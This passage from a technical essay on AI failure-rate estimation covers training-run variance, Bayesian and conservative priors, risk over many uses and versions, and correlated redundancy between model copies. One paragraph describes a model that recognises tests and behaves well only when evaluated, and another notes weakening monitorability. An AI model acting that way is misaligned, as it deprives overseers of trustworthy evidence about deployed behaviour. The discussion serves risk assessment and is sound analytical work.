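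| What the bound covers | Evidence it needs | 95% upper bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the deployed model | n clean tests of its weights | About 3/n | 1,000 tests: 0.3% |
| Average failure rate of the recipe | Tests of several models | Observed average plus about 1.8 standard errors, with ten models | Ten models, average 1%: about 1.3% |
| Share of bad runs | K good runs | 1 − 0.05^(1/K) | 1 run: 95%; 3 runs: 63%; 59 runs: 5% |

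A developer whose model passes 30,000 tests can therefore claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for that model, while the recipe could still produce a bad model up to 95% of the time. The recipe's risk matters mainly to anyone who plans to train another model with the same recipe, rather than to users of the tested model.

*ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a small Turkish language model, illustrates how much a release test result can depend on the training run. Three seeds of one recipe had 46, 30 and 59 failures on a test the developers call the identity gate. The previously released model, from an earlier recipe, had 38. A single seed could have made the new recipe look better or worse than the old one. The developers concluded that "two seeds cannot separate a recipe from a lottery at this scale" and began training three seeds per round.

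### Reading a nested simulation

Once the analyst has a posterior for θ, a *nested simulation* can carry it through the rest of the risk model. The outer loop samples uncertain facts such as θ, and the inner loop samples chance events. Each pass of the outer loop gives one probability of harm, and together the passes give a range. Unwin and colleagues used this method for reactor welds.

Jyrkama and Pandey (2015), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties*, show how people can misread that range. Their example is a nuclear plant pipe with a wall 40 millimetres thick. A crack starts after a random time, usually some decades, and then grows through the wall at about 5 millimetres a month, give or take 1. The estimated probability of a leak within 60 years is 0.96. If the analyst knows the distributions of the starting time and the growth rate, the true probability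 is a fixed number, and the estimate is uncertain only because the number of simulated trials is limited.

If an analyst nevertheless moves one of these variables, such as the growth rate, to the outer loop, the simulation gives a different leak probability for each growth rate. Jyrkama and Pandey call the resulting range a sensitivity bound rather than a margin of error around 0.96, because it shows how the probability would change if the analyst knew the growth rate. A nested simulation is the right tool when the parameters of the distributions are themselves uncertain, for example if nobody is sure how long cracks typically take to start.

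For one deployed model, θ is such a parameter because it sets the chance of failure at each use. The nested simulation is therefore appropriate, but its output can be misread in at least three ways. The first is to treat the range from 0.19% to 0.60% in the worked update, which describes the failure rate users would see in the long run, as doubt about whether the next use will fail. Given the prior and the tests, the chance that it will is the posterior mean, 0.37%.

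The second mistake is to expect a longer simulation to narrow the range. More simulated trials reduce noise in the calculation, but only further testing of the model can reduce uncertainty about θ. The third is to draw something in the outer loop that varies from use to use. The invented bad model fails on 0% of ordinary requests, 60% of borderline ones and 80% of jailbreak attempts. Drawing the request type in the outer loop would give a range from 0% to 80%, although θ for that model is exactly 2%.

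Jyrkama and Pandey's argument could also support an objection to treating the training draw separately, but the objection doesn't apply to a model that is used repeatedly. Before any tests, an analyst who knows that 5% of runs are bad can calculate that the first use will fail with probability 0.0011. On their reasoning, the values 0.0001 and 0.02 are only sensitivity bounds around that number. This is correct for a single use, and for a pipe's first leak, since nobody will ever observe how often that particular pipe would have leaked. But people use a deployed model many times, so they can soon observe its own failure rate as a frequency. The two values are therefore forecasts of what might happen, and a developer could reasonably prepare for each.

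### Conservative priors

Littlewood and Rushby warned that knowing how a team built a system tells you little about its reliability. The same objection applies to any prior based on a training recipe. The procedure partly allows for this, because a recipe whose runs differ widely gives a prior that carries only as much weight as a few tests. The shape of the prior is harder to get right, especially for runs that are much worse than the rest. Ten training runs will probably not include an accident that happens in one run in 50, so we couldn't tell from them how bad such a run would be.

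The 200 clean tests in the running example cut the probability of a bad model from 5% to 0.1% only because the example assumes that bad models fail on 2% of uses. If bad models failed on 0.1% of uses, which is still ten times the rate of good ones, they would pass 200 tests 82% of the time, and the probability of a bad model would fall only to 4.2%.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a method for assessors who don't trust themselves to specify a whole prior. As Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe it in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a probability that θ is below some value. The method then updates every prior consistent with those beliefs using the test results and gives the least favourable answer.

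Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that θ is at most 1 in 10,000 and says nothing more. Ten good runs of the recipe could support such a belief, since the eleventh would then be good with a probability of about 11/12 if the assessor started with no view about the share of bad runs. The assessor wants to claim that the deployed model's θ is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000, the value in its range that makes clean tests least likely. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but the model will still pass many tests. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

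$$\frac{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n}{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n + 0.1\,(1-0.001)^n}$$

which reaches 95% after about 830 tests. Without the prior belief, the 3/n rule would require about 3,000. If the assessor were only 50% confident at the start, the method would require about 3,270 tests, so a weak belief about the recipe saves nothing.

Salako and Muhammad emphasize that this kind of conservatism is relative to the claim. The least favourable prior for one claim can differ from that for another, and such a prior doesn't describe what the assessor really believes. Suppose the assessor in the example wants the chance that the next use fails rather than a bound on θ. No number of clean tests can bring the worst-case answer below 1 in 10,000, because a prior with all its weight at or just above that value satisfies everything the assessor has stated. To get a better answer, the assessor has to state more beliefs,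 and as these become more detailed, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian result.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, report that in the worst case, even an endless series of tests without a failure adds nothing to an assessor's confidence that a program is perfect, because a program with a tiny failure rate would pass them too. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that the program would probably never fail in service. For a reactor protection system that has to act about 100 times in 50 years, a rate of 1 in 10,000 demands gives a 99% chance of no failure. An AI assistant with a million uses a day would need a rate of about 1 in 36 billion uses to have the same chance over one year, and tests could not demonstrate a rate nearly that low.

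Evidence from earlier products can strengthen the prior. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* combines a system's own failure-free record with the records of similar systems from the same development process. With conventional software, the assessor has to argue that the earlier projects were comparable, which according to Zhao and colleagues requires, among other things, the same problem, similarly competent teams and the same engineering practices. Separate runs of a training recipe meet these conditions almost exactly, so evidence from one run applies more directly to another, but there are usually very few runs.

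Researchers have started to use related methods for machine learning. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a classifier that can produce false alarms and misses, and looks for the worst joint prior over the two error rates. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) updates beta priors for systems of several AI agents. It tries 32 priors from a wide range and reports the lowest and highest posterior means. The paper points out that this range is not a credible interval, because it reflects only the choice of prior and not the uncertainty from a limited number of tests. A developer would need to report both sources of uncertainty.

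### Tests that give too much confidence

These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". If a language model gives 1,000 answers to 50 requests, those tests are correlated, so the 3/n rule would be wrong for them. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), warns that priors that don't represent what the assessor knows can also make an assessment too pessimistic or too optimistic.

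Developers can also lose evidence by restarting the test count after a fix. Suppose a model fails 5 of 2,000 tests, the developer fine-tunes it to remove the problem, and the new version passes 2,000 fresh tests. Counting only the new tests gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15%. According to the NRC draft, Littlewood and Wright object that this is too optimistic, because the earlier failures are evidence of poor quality. They would assume that the fix achieved nothing and count 5 failures in 4,000 tests, which gives a bound of 0.26%. That bound is higher than necessary if the fix works, but it protects against a fix that works only on the failures the developer happened to find.

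Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI systems, also warns that a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested may appear harmless in tests and then behave differently in deployment. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean tests, only the 300 it didn't recognise are evidence about its behaviour in deployment, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the developer has learned nothing about θ, and neither a careful prior nor more tests of the same kind can fix that.

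The developer would then depend more on monitoring the deployed model. But tests by the UK AI Security Institute indicate that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

### What AI evaluations report

Many AI papers give confidence intervals that account only for the choice of test questions. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026) trained models to read chemical structures from images and calculated its intervals from the number of images each model got right. The paper states that these intervals "do not measure training-seed uncertainty", and explains that the researchers did not repeat any training runs because each took between 9.5 and 37.9 hours on a high-end GPU.

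*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) also gives intervals that treat the trained models as fixed, but reports the results for each training seed separately so that readers can see the variation. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports a standard deviation across seeds, but makes clear that these seeds control how a finished model generates its answers, so the figure doesn't measure variation between training runs. Chang and colleagues study variation between runs, but they resample only the prompts for the intervals in their same-seed experiment, and note that these intervals don't show what would happen with other pretrained models.

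An interval over questions is appropriate for estimating θ for a model that someone will deploy, because people will use that model's exact weights. It is the wrong interval for a claim that one training method is better than another, since that claim is about the average of many runs.

Variation between training seeds matters more in some cases than in others. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found standard deviations between seeds of 0.62 to 0.97 points on one measure of text quality. The intervals over test items were 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the training seed contributed more uncertainty than the choice of test items. Item-by-item comparisons found several differences between models on that measure, but intervals that accounted for the seed confirmed none of them.

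*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found much less variation. Five repeats of one fine-tuning run, all from the same starting weights, produced models that refused between 13% and 16% of harmful prompts. With only 100 prompts, the simple binomial formula gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way from the choice of prompts alone. Writing new prompts would have been more useful here than training more models. However, the five runs shared their pretraining, so this result doesn't show how much complete training runs would differ.

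A few papers include training variation in their intervals. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) finds that its intervals are wider when it resamples the three training seeds as well as the prompts than when it resamples only the prompts. The paper acknowledges that three seeds are too few to show the full range. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which studies whether models pick up traits from data that another model generated, calculates its intervals across five fine-tuning seeds. With only five seeds, the standard method multiplies the standard error by about 2.8 instead of 2. All five runs used the same generated data, so the intervals exclude any variation from regenerating it.

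In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two quantities that evaluators often mix up. According to a summary by the news site Executive Gov, *benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its estimated performance on a wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is closer to 1 − θ, as long as that population matches real use. Both quantities describe a particular model, so a developer who wants to know about the next training run needs a third quantity, the average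 over models from the recipe.

Frameworks for AI risk are less specific. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but doesn't define them. Developers must therefore decide for themselves whether their estimates should allow for training variation. Jackson and colleagues see Bayesian updating as a way to refine risk estimates as benchmark results, red-team findings and incidents come in. In such a model, the spread between training runs would supply the prior for θ, and the results for the deployed model would update it.

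Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihoods in bands that each cover an order of magnitude, which would make some training variation irrelevant. The posterior in the worked update runs from 0.19% to 0.60%, within the band from 0.1% to 1%, so a more precise figure would not change the assessment. In the running example, however, the failure rates of good and bad models are more than two orders of magnitude apart. An assessor who used the average of 0.11% would choose a band that contains neither kind of model, whereas 200 tests of the deployed weights would usually be enough to choose the right band.

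## Risk over many uses, many copies and successive versions

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a new AI system will cause a disaster in its first month of use. A natural way to extend the estimate to five years is to compound it. The system would have a 95% chance of getting through each of the 60 months, so the chance of a disaster would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. By the same reasoning, 60 copies running for one month would also carry a risk of about 95%.

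This reasoning fails if the 5% reflects uncertainty about the system itself. Perhaps 5% of training runs give a system that causes a disaster as soon as anyone switches it on, and the other 95% give one that never will. The total risk is then 5% after one month and still 5% after five years, because a system that gets through the first month must be one of the safe ones. Extra copies don't add to the risk either, since they are all safe or all unsafe.

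### Compounding requires independence

Compounding risk over months or copies is valid when the outcomes are independent. The labels "aleatory" and "epistemic" are only a rough guide to whether they are. The result of a training run is random, but the run happens once, so its risk doesn't compound over the life of the model. A fixed model can still fail independently on different inputs. If it mishandles 1% of all questions and nobody can predict which ones, each new question has a roughly independent 1% chance of going wrong, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 questions is about 63%.

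Most real estimates mix the two. If θ is the chance of failure per month (or per use) of the particular system, the chance of at least one failure in n months is

$$1 - \mathrm{E}\big[(1-\theta)^n\big]$$

where E averages over the possible values of θ. The analyst has to work out the long-run risk for each value of θ and only then take the average. For example, the 5% might be the average of a wide range of monthly rates, described by a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 19. The five-year risk is then 76%, compared with 95% if the rate is known to be 5% and 5% if the system is either safe or immediately disastrous. So a risk of "5% a month" cannot be converted into a five-year risk without knowing how much of it is doubt about the system.

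Engineers who design buildings against earthquakes make a similar mistake when they use the *ergodicity assumption*. A building's unknown strength is fixed once it is built, but the assumption treats it as if it were drawn afresh in each earthquake, as the shaking is. According to *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, the errors are negligible for small annual collapse rates but can be significant for lighter damage and over a building's whole lifetime. Beck (2024), in *The Ergodicity Assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, objects that the assumption violates the usual premise that damaging events are independent of one another. *Monte Carlo Integration with adaptive variance selection* (2019) calculates in the correct order, finding the failure probability over the whole design life for each possible structure and then averaging over the structures.

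Uncertainty about a system's surroundings has the same effect. *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012) notes that engineers often assume the loads on a structure are independent from year to year, although the loads share model and statistical uncertainties. If engineers have underestimated the typical load, they have underestimated it for every year. Similarly, a developer who has underestimated the share of inputs that are jailbreak attempts will see more failures than expected every day.

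### A thousand uses of one model

In the running example, 95% of training runs produce a good model that fails once in 10,000 uses, and 5% produce a bad one that fails once in 50. The table compares one fixed model with the mistaken calculation, which draws a new model from the recipe for every use.

| Uses | Expected failures (either way) | Chance of at least one failure, new model each use | Chance of at least one failure, one fixed model |
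|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 67% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 11 | 99.998% | 65% |

The 14% comes from the 5% chance of a bad model, which almost certainly fails within 1,000 uses, plus a 95% chance of a good model, which has a 9.5% chance of failing in that time. The expected number of failures is the same in both columns, so the fixed model must average more failures when it does fail. The mistaken calculation therefore always overstates the chance of at least one failure, but understates the chance of a very large number of failures.

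At a million uses a day, a good model and a bad one are both almost certain to fail at least once, but the good model fails about 100 times a day and the bad one about 20,000 times. The average is 1,095 failures a day.

The classification of the training draw doesn't affect decisions that depend only on the average, such as whether the service is worth running on average. If each failure costs $100, the expected cost is about $40 million a year under either classification. The classification does matter when the developer has to set money aside. If every use drew a new model, the year's bill would almost certainly be within $0.2 million of $40 million, and a reserve of $41 million would be ample. With one fixed model, the bill is either about $4 million or about $730 million, and the same reserve has a 1 in 20 chance of being far too small.

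If a regulator allows 1,000 failures a day, the mistaken calculation predicts a breach almost every day, while the fixed model has a 95% chance of never breaching the limit and a 5% chance of exceeding it by a factor of about 20. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, what matters is the chance of at least one, which over 1,000 uses is 14%, not the 67% that the mistaken calculation gives.

The expected number of failures is the same whether one model handles every use or each use draws a new model, but only if nobody reacts to the failures. Suppose the developer keeps replacements from separate training runs ready and swaps the model after any day with more than 1,000 failures. With one model at a time handling every use, the expected number of failures over a year then falls from about 400,000 to about 37,500, because a bad model lasts only a day. Swapping would not help if every use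 drew a new model, because there would be no bad model to remove.

### What survival shows

A fixed model that has worked for a while is probably one of the better ones. In the running example, the chance of a failure in the first 1,000 uses is 14%. If none occurs, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is 9.5%, the same as for a model known to be good. People who run large computer services know this pattern, since much of the risk from new hardware or code comes when they first switch it on.

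How much an analyst can infer from a clean record depends on the prior. In the running example, the only alternative to a good model is one that fails often enough to be detected quickly. An analyst who knows nothing about the recipe and starts from a uniform prior on θ learns much less. After n uses without a failure, the chance that the next n will also be failure-free is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. The chance that the next 9n will be failure-free is only about 1 in 10. A clean record on its own is therefore weak support for a promise about a much longer period.

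The inference also fails if the triggers for failure are rare. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Suppose a bad model fails only in a situation that comes up once in 100 million uses. At a million uses a day, it would have a 74% chance of no failures in its first month, so a month without failures would lower the probability of a bad model only from 5% to 3.8%. This is most worrying if the rare failure is the most harmful one.

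A change of conditions can make the record irrelevant, because θ depends on the usage distribution as well as on the model. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If an assistant has only answered questions, its developer can't infer from those answers how reliably it would handle email or payments. An AI system that intended harm but had not yet had an opportunity would also have a clean record.

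Finally, a clean record is good evidence only if someone would notice the failures. If there is a 10% chance that the developer's monitoring cannot detect the kind of failure that a bad model produces, the probability of a bad model never falls below about 0.5%, however long the clean record becomes. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes a similar limit for software testing. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but doubts about whether the test equipment is trustworthy then matter more than the number of tests.

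### Many copies at once

Copying a model increases its use, but every copy has the same weights from the same training run. A thousand copies running for a day handle as many requests as one copy running for a thousand days, so the expected number of failures is the same. Running more copies also produces evidence faster. With 10,000 copies running around the clock, a fault that occurs once in 5,000 years of execution would be expected to appear within about six months.

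The disadvantage is that there is less time to react. A developer with one copy can stop after the first few failures, but a developer with a million uses a day might have thousands before anyone reads the first report. One remedy is to release the model in stages. If the developer sends it only 1% of requests on the first day, a bad model fails about 200 times and a good one about once, so the developer can tell which it has before sending it the rest. This works because the same model serves a few people on the first day and everyone on the second.

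Aircraft designers use a fleet-wide calculation to set reliability requirements. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft electronics, which gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That calculation assumes that the rate is exactly one per billion hours. Suppose instead that engineers are 99% sure the design has no fault that could cause a catastrophic failure, but think there is a 1% chance that it has one that causes a failure every 10 million hours. The average rate is still one per billion hours, but the chance of any failure in the fleet is only about 1%. If the fault exists, the fleet will probably have about ten failures unless the airlines ground it first.

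### New versions

Each new training run is a new draw, and the risk of getting a bad model compounds over independent draws. A developer who releases a separately trained model every month, each with a 5% chance of being bad, has a 46% chance of releasing at least one bad model in a year. Versions that share a pretraining run are not independent. The table assumes that every version has a 5% chance of being bad and varies only where the problem arises.

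| Where bad models come from | Chance of at least one bad version in 12 | Chance that all 12 are bad | Expected number of bad months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate draw for each version | 46% | Practically zero | 0.6 |
| Half from the shared pretraining run, half from each post-training run | 29% | 2.5% | 0.6 |
| The shared pretraining run only | 5% | 5% | 0.6 |

A developer who mainly fears a long run of harm should therefore prefer separate draws, while one who fears even a single bad month should prefer a shared draw. Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment suggests that real training recipes fall between these cases, since the pretraining run and the post-training seed both affected how often models failed.

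Testing each version matters more than the number of versions. If each version is a separate draw and bad models fail on 2% of test requests, 200 clean tests of each model before release would reduce the 46% chance of at least one bad release to about 1%. That is 2,400 tests in a year. If the developer instead ran all 2,400 on the first version and released the other eleven untested, the chance would still be 43%.

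A new version can also fail on different inputs without failing more often. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) study *predictive churn*, the share of cases on which a model's prediction changes after an update. If one classifier is right 90% of the time and its replacement 91% of the time, they can disagree on 1% to 19% of cases. If an update to a language model moves its failures to different requests, known jailbreaks stop working but attackers may find others, and a user whose request was safe with the old version may get a harmful answer from the new one.

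Watson-Daniels and colleagues also found that developers can anticipate some of the churn. The examples on which several almost equally good models disagreed often included most of those whose predictions changed after an update. A developer who has trained a few models from one recipe could likewise use the models' disagreements to choose which requests to retest.

A developer may repair the existing model instead of retraining, but repairs improve it less over time. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that engineers repaired after every failure. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 units of running time, and after 130 it was 1,054. The estimate rose less than fourfold while total running time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove faults that cause fewer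 failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount.

### How much evidence carries over

The strictest approach gives a system's past record no weight once the system changes. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They find this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system radically less reliable, but they concede that it is hard to say how much less weight the old evidence should get after a change.

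For models from one recipe, measurements of the spread between runs give a rough answer. The recipe in the worked update produces models that fail on 1% of uses on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Suppose that pretraining accounts for five-eighths of the variance between runs, about its share in Chang and colleagues' experiment, and that the developer has tested the current version enough to know that its failure rate is 0.37%.

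If the next version keeps the pretrained weights and repeats only the post-training, its expected failure rate is about 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. That estimate is about as informative as one from 400 tests of the new version, even if the developer ran a million tests on the old one. If the next version has a new pretraining run, the expected rate goes back to 1%.

Often the developer has changed the recipe and believes that the new version is better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that giving the new version the same prior as the old one can be optimistic rather than cautious, even if the assessor is certain of the improvement. This is because a partial improvement can turn an obviously bad system into one whose faults are harder to detect.

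In the running example, suppose the new recipe is certain to be better than the old one, but only because its bad models fail on 0.1% of uses instead of 2%. After 1,000 clean tests, an old-recipe model is almost certainly good, and its expected failure rate is 0.010%. A new-recipe model still has a 2% chance of being bad, so its expected failure rate is 0.012%. The new recipe is better, but its bad models are more likely to pass the test, so passing is weaker evidence that a model is good. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the worst-case failure rate after 100,000 clean tests is about three times the rate the assessor would get by reusing the old system's prior.

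Assessors are rarely certain that a new system is an improvement, and even small doubts can greatly raise its worst-case expected failure rate. In another of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate for the new system is 11%. After 1,000 tests without a failure, it drops to about 0.1%, and further testing can't lower it below the 1 in 1,000 that the assessor assumed for the old system.

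Salako and colleagues apply similar methods to a self-driving car that moves to a new city. The aim is to be 95% confident that it causes fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. If all the evidence comes from one city, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets a target a hundred times stricter needs 75.5 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor also has miles from a previous city and is 95% confident that the new city is no more dangerous, the car can need far fewer miles in the new city, or even none.

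But the old record eventually stops helping. In the paper's examples, the benefit peaks at around 500 million miles in the old city. Beyond that, the longer the old record, the more miles the car needs in the new city. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs leave a small chance that the car is almost perfect in the old city and unsafe in the new one. As the old record grows, it becomes more likely that the car is almost perfect there rather than merely very good, and in the worst case this also makes that combination more likely. An assessor can avoid the problem by stating, if the evidence supports it, that a car that does extremely well in one city is unlikely to do badly in the other.

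### The whole sector

Across many developers, the variation between runs becomes a frequency again. If 200 developers each train their own model with the recipe from the running example, about 10 will have a bad one, give or take 3. If each model is used 50,000 times a day, the sector will have about 11,000 failures a day, give or take 3,000. A regulator can plan for that total, although each developer has either about 5 failures a day or about 1,000.

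The real sector is more concentrated, so averaging reduces the variance less. The variance of the sector's overall failure rate is V multiplied by the sum of the squares of the developers' shares of use. With five developers whose shares are 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, that sum is 0.32, about the same as for three developers of equal size. The largest developer has a 5% chance of having a bad model, which would mean at least 100 failures per 10,000 uses across the sector, compared with an average of 11. If several developers post-train the same openly available pretrained model, there are even fewer independent draws.

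The share of bad runs may be uncertain, and that uncertainty affects every developer who uses the recipe. Littlewood and colleagues describe two-stage Bayesian models that nuclear assessors have used for such cases. These models treat each system's failure rate as a draw from one distribution of unknown shape, and use failure data from all the systems to estimate that shape. Littlewood and colleagues warn that the assessor needs prior beliefs about the shape, which are hard to justify, and that the systems must be similar enough for their data to be pooled. A sector-wide regulator could collect the data, but systems from developers who use different recipes may not be similar enough.

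### Which event the probability describes

A reported probability is ambiguous unless the event it refers to is specified. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) illustrates this with a weather forecast. A "40% chance of rain" could mean that it rains on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case rain at some point is almost certain. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but that probability could be for harm from a single interaction or from at least one interaction during a year. It is usually low for a single interaction and much higher for a year, because it accumulates over users and time.

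How much higher depends on the training draw. For the running example at a million uses a day:

| Event | One fixed model | New model each use |
|---|---|---|
| A given use fails | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| A person who uses the service ten times a day meets a failure within a year | 34% | 98% |
| The service has at least one failure today | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| The service has more than 2,000 failures today | 5% | Practically zero |

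Gasiola and colleagues fear that providers will choose whichever definition makes their system look safest, which they call "risk hacking". The Act gives providers some room for this by letting them argue that a system on its high-risk list poses no significant risk in their case. A provider could also collect little data and report a probability of zero because it has seen no failures. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations. They also argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which considers how bad the harm could be before how likely it is, because an average can hide a rare but extreme outcome. For a deployed model, an average of 1,095 failures a day can hide a 5% chance of 20,000.

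The unit of exposure matters as well. Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring failures of flight-control electronics per flight rather than per hour, because the risk is highest at take-off and landing. For a chatbot, a rate per message may mislead if failures mostly happen late in long conversations, and a rate per conversation would be easier to apply to real use.

Applying a threshold on total harm also requires deciding what counts as one event. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it might help cause an event that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If a single jailbreak works on every copy of a model and a thousand companies each lose $2 million, the $2 billion total passes the threshold only if the losses count as one event. The copies' shared weights are a reason to count them that way, since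 all the losses come from the same weakness.

Jackson and colleagues describe the useful output of a risk model as the probability that a system exceeds some level of harm within a stated time. For a system that may run for years, analysts may find it easier to judge the chance that it ever becomes dangerous than the chance per month. But a monthly figure lets a developer limit how long the system runs, or prepare while the risk is still low. If an analyst reports the distribution of θ and the expected number of uses, rather than a single probability, readers can calculate any of these figures.

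## Redundancy with copies of one model and with separately trained models

Engineers often protect a system with two components, so that harm follows only if both fail. If each component fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million uses. When one AI instance (a running copy of a model) checks another, a failure of one is usually evidence that the other will fail too, because they have the same weights, receive the same input, or both. Squaring the failure rate therefore usually underestimates how often both fail.

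### Two copies of one model on different inputs

Suppose a bank uses two copies of one model to detect fraud. One copy reads the customer's message and the other reads the account's payment history, and a fraudulent payment goes through only if both miss it. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the two inputs as separate random draws from the usage distribution. A double failure is then the same as one model failing on two separate uses, so its probability depends on the mean m and the variance V of θ between runs, as in the earlier variance formula:

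$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathrm{E}[\theta^2] = m^2 + V$$

In the running example of good and bad models, the chance that both copies fail is 0.95 × 0.0001² + 0.05 × 0.02², or about 2.0 in 100,000. Squaring the average failure rate of 0.0011 gives only 1.2 in a million, about 17 times too low. Almost all of the risk comes from the 5% chance of a bad model, because then both copies are bad. With three copies, the correct figure is about 300 times the cube of the average.

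Nuclear risk analysts call this effect the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. As Drouin and colleagues explain, it arises because analysts estimate the failure rates of similar components from the same data. If the estimate is too low for one component, it is too low for the others. In their example, a system fails only if both of its motor-operated valves fail to open. Each valve has an average failure probability of 0.0015, with wide uncertainty. The chance that both fail is 2.3 in a million if the analyst treats the two uncertainties as independent, and 6.0 in a million if both valves depend on one uncertain number. The variance of that probability is about 50 times larger in the second case.

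The remedy is to draw one failure rate in each pass of the Monte Carlo simulation and use it for every component in the group. For copies of one model, that rate is θ, no matter how many copies the system contains.

Drouin and colleagues also warn about an earlier step. A large risk model contains so many combinations of failures that analysts delete those with probabilities below some cutoff. If the bank's analyst squared the average and used a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, they would delete the double failure even though its true probability is above the cutoff. A later simulation that handled the correlation properly could not bring it back.

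The nuclear industry's companion guidance, EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), addresses when analysts can leave out the correlation. As Drouin and colleagues describe it, the preferred approach is to include the correlation everywhere, but for a particular application analysts may instead show that the result doesn't depend on combinations of correlated failures. Drouin and colleagues note that showing this can take as much work as including the correlation.

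Testing the model makes a double failure much less likely, but squaring the average failure probability still underestimates the risk. After 200 tests without a failure, the chance that both copies fail drops from 2.0 in 100,000 to about 3.9 in 10 million, which is 27 times the square of the new average.

### When the correction is too conservative

Wilson and Hunt (2000), in *Problems with correlated data*, dispute the standard treatment. They argue that risk analysts misunderstand which data count as correlated, and that the theory gives an overly conservative answer even when analysts apply it as intended. In their view, assuming uncorrelated data is more realistic, though it still overestimates the failure frequency.

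Two valves of the same type may have different failure rates. If the shared distribution mostly describes how valves differ from one another, using one value for both wrongly makes them equally good or equally bad, and the correction overstates the risk. If it mostly describes doubt about the average valve, using one value is right. Drouin and colleagues expect the correlation to matter less as plants collect separate data on different groups of components.

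Copies of a model cannot differ in this way, because they have the same weights and therefore the same θ on the same mix of inputs. The correction is exact for copies, but it would be wrong for two models from separate training runs, each with its own input. The probability that both of those models fail would be 1.2 in a million, and a simulation that used one θ for both would overstate the risk 17-fold.

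Some correlation remains even between separate runs if the analyst is unsure what share of the recipe's runs are bad. If that share is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the chance that two separately trained models both fail on different inputs is about 1.8 in a million instead of 1.2. The analyst should draw the share once and use it for both models.

### Two copies on the same input

A checker often receives the same input as the first instance. At temperature 0, two copies of a model give the same answer to the same request, apart from small numerical differences. The second copy then adds almost no protection, and the probability that both fail is 0.0011.

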